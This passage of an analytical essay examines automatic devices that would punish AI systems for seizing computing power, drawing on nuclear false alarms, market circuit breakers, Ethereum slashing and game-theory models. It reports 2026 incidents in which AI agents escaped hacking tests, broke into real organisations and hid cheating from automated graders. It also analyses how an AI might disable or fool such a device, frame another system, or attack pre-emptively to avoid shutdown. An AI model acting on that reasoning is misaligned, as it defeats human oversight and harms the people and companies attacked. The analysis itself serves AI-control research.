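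These probabilities cover a whole play of the game, which might represent a year. To keep *f* below 0.67% over a year of a million runs a day, the monitor could raise at most one false alarm in about 55 billion runs. The monitor in the first example raises false alarms more than 500,000 times as often. The AI systems in that example make about 36 real attempts a year, so *p* is close to 1 and humans could accept an *f* of up to 67%. But with ten false alarms a day, a device that fired on every alarm would be practically certain to punish a harmless run within the year.

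Designers could reduce false alarms by setting the monitor to react only to the most blatant evidence, which would let some seizures go unpunished. Deterrence needs a *q* of only a little over 36% when false alarms are rare, so a monitor that caught half of all seizures would be good enough. This works only if the AI can't tell which seizures the monitor would miss. If it can, it will choose one of those, and *q* for that seizure will be close to zero.

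### Four nuclear false alarms

Missile warning is the best-documented example of sensitive machines monitoring for a very rare event. Hart and Goldwater (1980) counted the American alarms from January 1979 to June 1980 in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. Officers at the main command posts held 3,703 routine conferences about signals that turned out to be unthreatening, and 147 about possible threats to North America. Four alarms reached the next level, a "threat assessment conference", which brings in more senior officials such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

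All four alarms were false. One came from a rocket body falling out of orbit, one from a Soviet training launch, and two from computer errors. A device that retaliated whenever an alarm reached this level would have launched a nuclear strike by mistake four times in eighteen months. That count is slightly too high, because in June 1980 the duty officer called the conference partly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat.

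The two computer errors, and two later alarms in Moscow, are the best-known cases.

| Date | Faulty signal | Time involved | What stopped a launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | A simulated attack appeared on live American screens | Less than six minutes to judge it false, by the Pentagon's account | Satellites and radars showed no missiles |
| 3 June 1980 | A faulty chip replaced zeros with twos in messages about incoming missiles | Doubts within minutes, 32 minutes until the conference ended | Sensors showed nothing, and command posts received different numbers |
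| 26 September 1983 | Soviet satellites registered sunlit clouds as five missile launches | Minutes | The duty officer's judgment, and ground radar that showed nothing |
| 25 January 1995 | Russian radar picked up a Norwegian research rocket | About ten minutes, by most accounts | Tracking showed that it was flying away from Russia |

In 1979 a test scenario appeared on the live display at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for attacks. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, received a call reporting that 250 Soviet missiles were on their way, then a second call putting the number at 2,200. He knew the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. He was a minute away from calling Carter when a third call reported that other warning systems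 showed nothing.

Defense Secretary Harold Brown was reassured. In a memorandum to Carter that accompanies Odom (1979), *NORAD False Alarm*, he wrote that officers had noticed inconsistencies within a minute and that the design let human judgment override computer mistakes. But according to a later National Security Archive publication, NORAD concluded eight minutes into the alarm that an attack was under way. The two accounts are hard to reconcile. If the later one is right, people at one command post believed the false alarm, and the other command posts prevented a mistake.

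The 1980 alarm shows that automatic steps can continue after an error has been caught. Bomber crews started their engines because they had orders to do so at any sign of attack. In the Pacific, an airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat, because convening the conference had triggered its departure. Engineers then installed a program to catch the fault. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memorandum from Brown to Carter, the program failed to stop the same error three days later, and crews started their engines again. NORAD could not make the suspect chip fail again in tests. The owners of a punishment device might likewise be unable to find out why it had fired.

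In 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel at a bunker near Moscow, had to decide how to respond to the warning. According to armscontrol.ru, he reasoned that nobody starts a war with just five missiles. According to Physics Today, he also distrusted the satellites, and ground radar later showed nothing unusual. Norway told Russia in advance about its 1995 rocket launch, but the message did not reach the radar crews, and officers activated President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase.

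*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues that if an AI had been in control in 1983, the false alarm could have triggered a nuclear war. That depends on the rule the AI followed. A device that fired on the satellite warning alone would have launched, but one that waited for ground radar to confirm the attack would not have. In 1979 and 1980, people recognized the false alarms mostly because independent sensors showed no attack, which a machine could also check. Petrov's reasoning about how wars begin would have been much harder to write into a rule beforehand.

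There might be no independent second sensor to confirm a seizure of computing capacity. Infrared satellites and radar detect missiles by different physical effects, but most evidence about an AI system's conduct comes from computer logs, and several monitors may depend on the same logs.

### When operators trusted the machine

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet near the Kuwaiti border and killed both crew members. The Patriot's computer had classified the jet as a missile aimed at the battery's radar, and the battery had received no valid identification signal from the jet. A British board of inquiry found that the Patriot's operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire. A Pentagon advisory panel later noted that the system was largely automatic and that the army had trained its operators to trust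 the software.

People were present in this case, as in 1979 and 1980, but they had less time and no independent source that contradicted the computer. The crew also believed they were the target, so waiting looked dangerous. Officials would be in a similar position if they had to confirm the punishment of an AI system within a minute, with only the monitor's report as evidence.

Historical records probably overstate how well people catch such errors. If officers had believed one of the nuclear alarms and launched, there might be nobody left to study the error. Many lesser errors also went uncounted. Hart and Goldwater found that before June 1980 NORAD kept no record of false messages from its computers, although its spokesmen thought such messages might occur two or three times a year. Brown advised Carter to pursue repairs "with a minimum of publicity", and the public did not learn until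 2012 of a brief false alarm in May 1980.

Luck may also have helped. According to the National Security Archive, the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that the same errors could have been more dangerous during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test. A device to punish an AI system would matter most in a crisis, when officials would be least inclined to dismiss an alarm.

### The OpenAI incident of July 2026

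The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July had escaped from a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards for the test. An automatic device could have fired at different times and at different targets, depending on how its designers had defined the trigger.

A sensitive trigger would have fired early. According to OpenAI, a security tool alerted staff on 27 June that agents were scanning its internal network. Staff traced the activity to a hacking test and advised that there was no need to stop it. After another alert on 5 July, they took a compromised server offline, but the tests resumed two days later, and on 8 July agents reached the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such warnings.

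In this case, unlike the nuclear ones, people dismissed true alarms. Brown had warned in 1980 that repeated false alarms must not lead people to ignore a real one. A device that stopped the test on 27 June would have acted two weeks before the breach. But hacking tests are full of suspicious activity, so the same device would presumably have stopped many harmless tests too.

A trigger that required an actual break-in would have fired late. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) notes that the company did not know which model was responsible. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own agents until 20 July. For those four days, a device would have had evidence of the break-in but no identified system to punish.

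The device would then have had too many candidates for punishment. An internal research model did most of the damage, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI had already released, took part. On 19 July, agents running a third model regained control of an OpenAI server using material that earlier agents had left behind. Punishing every copy of GPT-5.6 Sol would have cut off customers whose agents had done nothing wrong.

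Even a narrow measure can affect people it was not aimed at. The export controls that stopped two Anthropic models in June 2026 applied only to foreign nationals. Roll Call reports that Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time.

The break-in did happen, so punishing the models responsible would not have been a false alarm. It is less clear whether it would have been fair or useful. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the models did not know they were hacking, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI's technical report, published the following month, makes this harder to believe, because it found that the models sometimes tampered with their outputs to hide their cheating from the automated grader.

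The report also shows that OpenAI had helped to create the problem. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board. The company had also unintentionally rewarded similar shortcuts in training, so a later penalty would have worked against habits that training had reinforced.

### The Anthropic incidents

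Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during exercises in which they had to find hidden information on another machine. According to the prompt, they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the connection live. The earliest incidents date from April, and Anthropic discovered them all on 24 July, when it reviewed old tests after OpenAI's disclosure. The two organisations it could reach had noticed nothing, and a device that relied on victims' reports would have missed all three break-ins.

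The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it was attacking a real company, and continued. In two of them it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise.
- Claude Mythos 5 noted that publishing a malicious software package would be wrong on the real internet, then talked itself back into believing that it was in a simulation. The package ran on 15 real systems.
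- An internal research model concluded that its target was real and stopped without being told to.

A rule against unauthorised access would punish all three alike. The research model would gain nothing by stopping, since it would already have triggered the punishment. This is a serious flaw, because stopping unprompted is the behaviour Anthropic most wants to see.

A rule against knowingly attacking a real system would spare the research model and probably Mythos 5, but someone would have to judge what each model believed. The rule would also reward a system for persuading itself that nothing around it was real. Mythos 5 took the computers' 2026 date as proof that the environment was staged.

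Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. It has an interest in that conclusion, but the misconfigured connection supports it. Punishing the models would have done little to correct the human error, while a penalty on the companies that ran the tests might have encouraged them to check their connections.

### Which trigger would have worked?

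It is unclear whether the AI Kill Switch Act's exclusion for testing would cover the incidents at either company. The U.S. Congress text requires red-teaming to take place in a controlled environment, so a red-teaming test that escapes that environment might no longer qualify, but the text sets no such condition for other structured testing. A draft with this exclusion is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, so the exclusion was probably not written with escaped tests in mind.

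| Trigger | OpenAI's agents | Anthropic's models |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious network activity | Fires on 27 June, before the breach | No alert on record |
| A break-in traced to a model | Fires on 20 July, a week after the breach | Fires on 24 July, up to three months late |
| A "covered incident" under the bill | Arguable, since the agents pursued an unintended way to pass the test | Probably not, since the models pursued the goal they were given |
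| Knowingly attacking a real system | Probably fires, if someone can interpret the agents' reasoning | Fires on Opus 4.7, probably not on the others |

The early trigger would have been the most useful for preventing harm, but also the most likely to fire by mistake, so it suits a response that does little harm if made by mistake. OpenAI has since adopted such a response. The most severe alerts now page staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

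In the retaliation game, humans lose 9 points from a false alarm. If they lost only 0.1 points from a mistaken pause, and the threat of a pause deterred the AI completely, they could tolerate an *f* of up to 60% instead of 0.67% when *p* is 1%. But a pause that does humans so little harm may do the AI little harm too. It could still stop an attack in progress, but it would give the AI hardly any reason not to try one.

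## Could someone set the device off on purpose?

Someone could set the device off on purpose if its trigger depends on evidence that outsiders can fake or influence. Engineers can measure how often accidental alarms happen and try to reduce them, but faked alarms depend on whether someone has a reason to cause them. Anyone can learn from a published rule how to bring about the penalty, and a heavier penalty may give people more reason to fake the trigger.

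Requiring two independent monitors to agree is a common protection against accidents, because both are unlikely to err at the same time. It protects less well against deliberate triggering, since someone able to deceive both monitors could make them err together.

### Who would want it to fire?

A company gains if a shutdown sends a rival's customers to it. Suppose an AI system earns $20 million a day, and a third of that business moves to a competitor during a shutdown. The competitor takes in almost $7 million more each day, and some of the customers may stay after the shutdown ends. A hostile state might care less about the money than about stopping another country's freight and payments.

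Other people might want the damage itself. No terrorist group has the nuclear arsenal needed for a large electromagnetic pulse attack, but if a government connected its arsenal to a trigger, a group would only have to set off the trigger. A blackmailer could threaten to set it off unless paid.

An AI system might set the device off to get another system blamed for its own seizure, to take over the work of a system that humans then shut down, or to discredit the device. Suppose humans would scrap the device after one mistaken punishment. An AI system that provoked a mistaken punishment against itself would lose 7 points in the retaliation game (−5 instead of 2). If it survived, it would then gain 4 points from each later seizure (6 instead of 2), so two seizures would more than make up for the loss. It would do even better if another system were punished instead.

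### Catalytic war

Cold War strategists worried about a similar danger called catalytic war, in which a third party provokes two others into fighting each other and escapes unharmed. According to the Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, the main fear was that a small or new nuclear power would deliberately start a war between the United States and the Soviet Union.

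The Soviet government raised the problem at arms control talks in Vienna in April 1970. A note to *Letter From the Chief of the Delegation* (1970), by the chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith, quotes his telegram saying that his Soviet counterpart wanted, among other things, measures against war through "provocative attack by a third party". The only concrete example was a geographic limit on patrols by missile submarines, presumably because a missile fired underwater does not show whose submarine fired it.

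Johnson (2021) acknowledges in *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy* that no catalytic war ever happened and that many people considered the idea unworkable. But Johnson thinks such a war has become more plausible, because a third party may no longer need a nuclear weapon and might only have to corrupt the information that leaders rely on. In 2016, for example, Pakistan's defence minister responded to a fake news report of an Israeli nuclear threat against Pakistan by writing on Twitter that his country had nuclear weapons too. Israel's defence ministry then exposed the report as false.

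This shows that a senior official can believe a fake threat, but it's weak evidence that a fake could start a war. The minister answered with a tweet, and there was time to correct him. Johnson's examples of escalation are fictional.

A commitment device would remove much of that protection. A third party trying to start a catalytic war has to convince leaders who have strong reasons to hesitate, but one trying to set off an automatic device only has to satisfy its trigger. Under the informal proposal described earlier, the American and Chinese governments would hold switches for each other's leading AI companies. If those switches worked automatically, a third party could fake misconduct by one system in each country and have both shut down.

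### Hiding behind a likelier suspect

States already try to shift blame for cyberattacks. According to American authorities, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) cites this case in support of a model in which a defender has imperfect evidence about which of several potential attackers attacked it, and wants to retaliate only against the guilty one. If one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more and the others less, so the others become more aggressive too.

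The same thing could happen with two AI systems, A and B. Suppose the evidence after a seizure points to the guilty system 70% of the time and to the innocent one 30% of the time. If A has been responsible for nine out of ten seizures, then even when the evidence points to B, there is a 79% chance that A did it. Officials who punished a system only when it was more likely than not to be guilty would never punish B, so B could seize capacity without being punished. Wolitzky made the same point about governments to MIT News, saying that if their first instinct is always to blame Russia and China, then North Korea and Iran can attack with impunity.

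A device that simply followed the evidence would punish B for 70% of B's own seizures. That is enough to deter B, even though B would also have a 30% chance of being punished whenever A seized something. But if A carried on as before, most of B's punishments would be for A's seizures.

Precommitment can therefore help when the culprit is uncertain. Baliga and colleagues likewise find that deterrence improves if the defender can commit to a policy in advance. Under the best policy in their model, the defender may retaliate less when the evidence is especially ambiguous, and is harsher only toward the adversaries that are easiest to deter, who may not be the most aggressive.

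They also find that attackers are most likely to be imitated if they are aggressive or if their attacks are easy to detect and attribute. An AI system that had already broken out of a test would be an obvious one to frame. A guilty system could exploit this by claiming that someone had framed it.

Investigators can blame the wrong party even when nobody is trying to frame it. In 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible military action in Iraq, it discovered attacks on Defense Department networks that appeared to come from Abu Dhabi. Investigators at first blamed Iraq, and the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The attackers turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

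### When nobody wants the halt

People can also set off an automatic rule by trying to escape it. Stock exchanges use circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far. On 1 January 2016 China introduced one that stopped trading for 15 minutes if an index of large companies rose or fell by 5%, and for the rest of the day if the change reached 7%.

On 4 January, the first trading day, prices had fallen 5% by about 13:13 and plunged again when trading resumed, according to CFA Institute's *China’s Circuit Breaker* (2016). On 7 January the market closed after 13 minutes of trading. Regulators suspended the rule that evening, making it the shortest-lived trading rule in the history of China's markets, according to Caixin's *New Stock Market 'Circuit Breakers' Last Just Four Days* (2016).

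One explanation is the "magnet effect", in which traders who expect a halt rush to sell before trading stops, and their selling triggers the halt. Fortune's *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout* (2016) reports that analysts considered the two trigger levels too low and too close together. The regulator's spokesman denied that the circuit breaker was the main cause of the slump but conceded that it had done more harm than good.

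Researchers disagree about whether the magnet effect occurred. *Do Circuit Breakers Impede Trading Behavior?* examined prices within each day and found no such effect between the two levels. Kim, Suardi and Zhao, in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, found that the halts delayed price discovery (the process by which trading reveals what shares are worth) and contributed to volatility. They link the magnet effect near the trigger levels to differences in what traders knew and to a shortage of buyers. Trading was halted on only two days, so it's hard to tell how much the rule contributed and how much the market was falling anyway.

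If the effect is real, a device for punishing AI systems could have a similar one. Customers who expected a suspension might hurry to make payments and copy their data, and a monitor might mistake the surge for a seizure, even though none of the customers wanted the device to fire.

### Ethereum's automatic penalties

Ethereum shows how an automatic penalty can resist faking. It is a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. Its validators propose and vote on new blocks of transactions, and each puts up a deposit in ether, Ethereum's currency. If a validator contradicts itself in certain ways, the software takes part of its deposit and expels it, a penalty called slashing.

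eth2book's *Slashing*, a chapter of an online handbook by Benjamin Edgington, lists narrow offences: proposing two different blocks for the same position and casting votes that conflict in specified ways. Validators sign their messages with a private cryptographic key, so two contradictory messages are enough to prove an offence. Whoever proposes the next block can include this evidence and earn a small reward. The other computers check it, and the first deduction follows immediately, without a hearing. The reward does not encourage false accusations, because nobody can produce the signatures without the validator's key.

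A second deduction follows 18 days later. Its size depends on how much other stake the network slashed in the 18 days before and after the offence. If the offenders together hold a fraction *s* of all deposits, each loses a fraction 3*s* of its own, up to the whole deposit. If 40 out of 1.2 million validators with equal deposits offended, each would lose about 0.01%. If a third of all validators offended together, they would lose their whole deposits. The deduction is therefore small for an isolated mistake and large for a coordinated attack. This would be harder to copy for AI systems, because thousands of copies of one model could make the same mistake at once without coordinating.

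Slashing is rare. AMBCrypto, a cryptocurrency news site, reported that fewer than 500 of 1.2 million validators had been slashed since 2020, or about 0.04%, though this figure is approximate. According to Edgington, every known case but one happened because an operator ran the same keys on two machines at once, perhaps to keep a validator online if one machine failed. The exception was a validator that attacked a relay, a service that supplies validators with blocks.

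#### The mass slashing of September 2025

On 10 September 2025 the network slashed 40 validators that used SSV Network, a service that divides a validator's work among several operators. According to SSV Network's *Post-Mortem* (2025), one was slashed at 11:51 UTC and a group of 39 at 13:17. SSV contacted the group's owner, Ankr, which shut down the affected operators at 13:45. Two hours later Ankr confirmed that a maintenance mistake had left a second copy of the validators running elsewhere. The cause of the first slashing was still under investigation when SSV published its account.

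SSV had an interest in blaming someone else, but Ankr admitted the mistake, and EthStaker's *Mass Slashing Event 10 Sep 2025* (2025) also attributes the slashings to operator error rather than software. CryptoSlate's *Ethereum slashing wipes funds of 40 validators punished for double-signing* reports that one validator lost 0.3 ether, about $1,300. If all 40 lost as much, the total would be around $52,000.

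Ankr had broken the rule, so this was not a false alarm. But the rule exists to deter attacks, and Ankr had not attacked anyone. Almost everyone the network has slashed was careless, not malicious. The penalty may have deterred attackers, or few people may have wanted to attack in this way, and we can't tell which from the number of slashings. Edgington considers the first deduction too harsh on small operators who misconfigure their machines.

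A fixed deposit is also a limited deterrent. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) warn in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* that monitoring and penalising violations works poorly when a single violation can be extremely profitable. They cite a case in which someone exploited this weakness, causing a $20 million loss.

### Proof and judgment

Slashing is hard to fake because the offence is itself a cryptographic record. But a signature proves only which key signed a message, not who used the key or why, so someone who stole a validator's key could frame its owner.

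Most of the AI behaviour people fear leaves no such record. Two of the triggers in the AI Kill Switch Act, loss of control and concealment, require someone to judge what a developer intended or what a system hid. A rival could try to influence that judgment with misleading evidence, and the system's developer could do the same in its defence.

| Trigger | Evidence | Who could cause or fake it |
|---|---|---|
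| A validator contradicts itself | Two signed messages | Someone with its key |
| An index falls by 7% | Prices on the exchange | Traders who sell enough shares |
| An AI system breaks into a computer | Logs and an investigation | Someone who can alter the records or imitate the system |
| An AI system conceals a capability | Expert judgment | Someone who can mislead the experts |

Sun and colleagues point out that a perfectly credible commitment can still fail if its inputs are inaccurate. In that case, a better executor would only make the device carry out the wrong punishment more reliably.

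A regulator could make some AI offences provable. It could require companies to sign a report of the computing power each system used, and penalise any company that signed two different reports for the same period. This would catch contradictory reports, but not a consistent lie or a seizure that was never recorded. Ethereum's designers had an easier task because signing messages is most of what a validator does. An AI system that runs freight and payments can do harm in many ways without signing anything, so a device that punished only provable offences would leave most seizures unpunished.

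### Defences and the time they take

If the device uses several independent sensors, a spoofer has to deceive all of them. In the nuclear false alarms, officers could compare satellite data with radar data within minutes. A similar check on an AI system might compare computer logs with electricity meter readings, which would also take minutes. But the readings could not show whether anyone had authorised the computing.

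Authenticated logs are records that a machine signs as it writes them, so that investigators can detect later changes. Signing takes a fraction of a second, but collecting and reading the logs takes longer. In September 2025 SSV received logs on the 39 validators 85 minutes after it detected the slashing, and the last logs on the single validator took more than three hours. The people involved were cooperating, but a company accused of losing control of its AI system might not.

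Attribution before penalty means that nobody is punished until investigators have identified the culprit. Ankr found its own mistake in about two and a half hours. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face break-in to its agents four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. Attribution can take much longer if the victim doesn't realise it was attacked. Stuxnet, a computer worm, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant for more than a year while the Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetence or domestic sabotage.

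These delays can weaken deterrence. In the earlier licensing example, chip licences had to last less than seven days. If attribution took four days, they would have to last less than three.

Baliga and colleagues find that a defender can similarly weaken deterrence by demanding too much certainty about the culprit. In the retaliation game, the threat would fail if about 36% or fewer of real seizures met the standard of proof.

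One compromise would be to pause the accused system immediately and punish it only after investigators had established that it was responsible. This would thwart someone who wanted to trigger the full penalty, but a rival that only wanted a competitor offline for a few days could still achieve that through the pause. The pause would therefore have to be short and end automatically unless investigators found more evidence against the system.

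## Does binding retaliation make conflict more likely?

Binding retaliation makes conflict less likely if the AI system cannot disable the device and expects humans to leave it alone when it complies. If either condition fails, the device may cause the conflict it was meant to prevent. The retaliation game assumes the second condition, because an AI system that complies keeps its payoff of 2, but in practice humans might shut down a compliant system anyway.

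### When each side expects an attack

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) models a contest between humans and a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with theirs. The AI is roughly as capable as humans, and each side can attack the other or ignore it. A human attack could mean shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it. An AI attack is anything that stops humans from pursuing their goals. Each side would try to disable the other permanently, because an opponent that is still able to act could strike back.

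Salib and Goldstein expect humans to attack because the law treats an AI system as property. A company whose system shares 40% of its goals would prefer one that shares 80%, and it can legally delete the old one at any time. The government would probably side with the company if the system resisted, so a system that can work this out has a reason to attack first.

The table shows their illustrative payoffs, with a column added for a retaliation device. The device has a 60% chance of reducing an attacking AI's payoff to 0, which is what the AI gets if humans destroy it. The device does not affect the humans' payoffs.

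| | AI attacks, no device | AI attacks, device installed | AI ignores humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | Humans 1,000, AI 1,000 | Humans 1,000, AI 400 | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| Humans ignore the AI | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | Humans 0, AI 2,000 | Humans 3,000, AI 3,000 |

Without the device, the two sides face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both end up with 1,000 when they could have had 3,000 each.

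The device removes the AI's reason to attack only if humans ignore it. In that case, the AI now gets 2,000 from attacking and 3,000 from ignoring humans. But humans still gain by attacking, and if they do, the AI gets 400 by fighting back and 0 by doing nothing. Even if the device worked 99% of the time, the AI would still be slightly better off fighting. Salib and Goldstein similarly argue that legal penalties cannot deter an AI that already expects humans to destroy it.

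The retaliation game has the same weakness. Suppose humans might shut down a compliant system because they have a better one, and that this is as bad for the system as punishment. These shutdowns then have the same effect as false alarms, so a 50% chance of being replaced raises the probability of punishment needed to deter the system to 68%. If replacement is certain, no device can deter the system. Developers routinely retire models, so this could matter in practice.

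Humans would therefore need a second commitment, not to attack an AI that leaves them alone. In Salib and Goldstein's game, a penalty of more than 2,000 for attacking would be enough to deter humans. This penalty and the retaliation device together would make peace the best choice for both sides.

All this assumes that a surprise attack leaves the attacker better off than peace would. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games could describe the situation, and say they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape. An AI that relied on people to repair its data centres might prefer peace even without a commitment device.

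### Rights as another way to bind

Salib and Goldstein's own remedy is to make peace worth more to the AI. They first consider giving it a right not to be deleted or retrained. Humans would still make the AI work mostly for them, but it would get 1,500 from obeying, more than the 1,000 it would get from a war. Humans would get 3,500 if it obeyed.

This arrangement is fragile. If a successful surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, there would be too little to satisfy both sides, because the AI needs more than 1,000 and humans need more than 3,000. Humans would also be tempted to withdraw the right later, since whatever the right gives the AI comes at their expense. A promise to spare an AI can therefore be time-inconsistent, just as a threat to punish it can.

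"AI Rights for Human Safety" proposes instead that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. An AI could then sell a vaccine formula in exchange for computing power, and a court would enforce the deal. In the paper's model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 exchanges both have earned more than the 5,000 they could have got from a surprise attack. Humans would have a reason to respect these rights because they would also profit from the trade.

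The model leaves out discounting, which means giving less weight to later gains. More exchanges can make up for discounting only if the discount is tiny, although Salib and Goldstein say that more exchanges would generally be enough. If each exchange counted for 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series would be worth only 3,000. The discount would have to be below 0.06% for trade to beat an attack. More valuable exchanges would allow a larger discount, but an AI that expected humans to cancel its rights soon might still attack.

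Trade also requires humans to have something to offer. Salib and Goldstein argue that humans still could, even if AI systems were better at every task. An AI short of chips might pay people to maintain its servers so that it could use its chips for something more valuable. But if it were short of energy, which people also need, it might prefer to let them starve.

In the retaliation game, if trade raised the AI's payoff for complying from 2 to 5, the probability of punishment needed to deter it would fall from 36% to about 9%. If complying were worth more than 6, humans would not need a device. Rights would also give an AI money and market access that courts could take away. Salib and Goldstein suggest in a footnote that a "dead hand" system, set to destroy resources the AI wanted if it took over, might keep trade attractive for longer.

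Even with trade, attacking is the best response to an expected attack. If trade is worth 6,000 to each side, the AI should trade only when it thinks the chance of a human attack is below 50%. A device that punishes 40% of AI attacks would raise this limit to about 83%, making peace more robust unless installing the device convinced the AI that humans were preparing to attack.

Rights could also help an AI become dangerous, because it could spend its earnings on weapons or self-improvement. Salib and Goldstein would forbid both without human oversight. They argue that rights would at worst delay a war that would have happened anyway, but this follows only if their prisoner's dilemma is the right starting point.

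### Bargaining while power shifts

Two sides that want the same resources usually have a reason to make a deal. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* explains this with a standard model in which war is a costly lottery. Let *p* be side A's chance of winning and *d* the share of the resources that war destroys. War is worth *p*(1 − *d*) to A and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to B. These add up to only 1 − *d*, so some division of the resources is always better for both sides than fighting. If the odds are even and war destroys 20% of the resources, each side expects 40% from war, so both should prefer an even split.

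A retaliation device would make war more destructive. If war destroyed 60%, each side would expect only 20% from fighting, which would leave more room for a deal. In this model, a device that both sides believe in therefore makes peace more likely.

Humans and the AI may not both believe the device will work. Suppose humans trust it, conclude that the AI would accept any share above 20%, and offer 30%. If the AI thinks it can disable the device, it expects 40% from war and refuses the offer. Goldstein thinks humans and AI systems are especially likely to disagree about who would win, because test scores do not translate into chances of victory, there have been no earlier wars to learn from, and either side might bluff.

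Deals also fail when one side is becoming stronger. Suppose the two sides divide one unit of resources now and another later, and the winner of a war now takes both. Humans have a 90% chance of winning now but only a 10% chance later, because the AI is improving. If war destroys 20% of the resources, fighting now is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.44 to humans. If they keep the peace, they can get at most 1 now and 0.28 later, because the AI could then get 0.72 by fighting. Since 1.28 is less than 1.44, humans attack now. The AI could promise to demand less later, but humans would have no reason to believe it.

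A durable device could solve this problem. If a later AI attack would destroy 60% instead of 20%, the AI could get only 0.36 by fighting, and peace would be worth up to 1.64 to humans. But if humans expected the AI to have learned to disable the device by then, they would again prefer to attack now. Goldstein warns that sudden shifts in power are particularly dangerous, and that AI systems sometimes gain abilities abruptly as developers train them with more computing power.

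A deal can itself shift power. In Goldstein's example, an AI that accepts an off-switch becomes weaker in later disputes. A punishment device weakens an AI in the same way, so an AI that sees humans building one has a reason to act before they finish. Humans would be safer installing it while the AI is still too weak to resist.

Countries face a similar problem with each other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, consider preventive war particularly plausible if a country cannot credibly promise not to use highly capable AI to dominate its rivals. A device that punishes AI systems would not make that promise more credible.

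### The device as the first target

After humans install a device, the AI can try to disable it before seizing anything. If the attempt succeeds with probability *s*, the chance of punishment falls from *q* to *q*(1 − *s*). If *q* is 90%, deterrence in the retaliation game fails once *s* passes about 60%.

Humans may then be worse off than without the device. If *s* is 70%, the AI seizes the computing capacity and the device punishes it 27% of the time. Humans get 3.2 on average instead of 4, even before counting any damage from the attack on the device. That damage could be considerable, because the AI may have to attack a power station, a satellite link or the officials who have orders to punish it.

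The device must also punish failed attempts to disable it. Otherwise the AI could try in secret, comply whenever it failed, and lose nothing by trying. If the AI has an even chance of succeeding, the device has to punish about 57% of failed attempts to deter it. If the chance is one in ten, punishing about 6% is enough. The sealed chip enclosures described earlier respond to tampering by wiping their keys. But the more kinds of interference a device punishes, the more likely it is that ordinary maintenance will trigger the punishment.

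An AI's chance of disabling the device probably rises as it becomes more capable. If it expected that chance to pass 60% next year, it might comply until then, and humans could learn little from its good behaviour about whether the device still worked. Humans who suspected this might shut the AI down while they still could, and an AI that foresaw the shutdown would have a reason to act sooner.

### When both sides bind themselves

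An AI might also commit itself, for example by handing control to a program that will seize the capacity whatever humans threaten. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, DiGiovanni describes what can happen when two AI systems make such commitments. If one insists on 50% of a resource and the other on 70%, they cannot agree, and each does whatever it had committed to do if bargaining failed, which may mean conflict.

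Each side in the retaliation game gains by committing first, but if both commit without seeing the other's commitment, the AI seizes the capacity and the device punishes it. This situation is sometimes called a commitment race.

Humans who cannot tell whether the AI has already committed should install the device only if they think the chance that it has is below two thirds, the same limit that applies to other reasons a threat might fail. They could wait and find out, but the AI might use the delay to commit first. DiGiovanni points out that a system might avoid learning about the other side's commitments so that the other side gains nothing by making them. If both sides do this, neither will know beforehand that their commitments conflict.

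Commitments could instead be conditional. DiGiovanni describes a program that demands everything if it can prove that the other side will give in, and otherwise accepts no less than half. Two such programs could settle for equal shares. A human commitment device could check whether the AI had already committed, and offer it a compromise if it had. But the compromise would have to be no better for the AI than complying, or it would reward the AI for committing first.

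DiGiovanni's model involves only AI systems and assumes that all their commitments are credible. Humans might do worse in such a race, because AI systems may be able to make commitments that humans cannot. There is little experimental evidence, but in Payne's simulated nuclear crises, conflict escalated faster when both sides found each other highly credible.

### When there is nothing left to lose

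A device that imposes its full penalty for a small offence gives an AI no incentive to stop there rather than commit a larger one. Economists call this incentive marginal deterrence. Salib and Goldstein cite the economist George Stigler on capital punishment, which leaves no harsher penalty for a worse crime. If taking a tenth of the computing capacity brings the same penalty as taking all of it, the penalty gives an AI that has decided to take some no reason to leave the rest.

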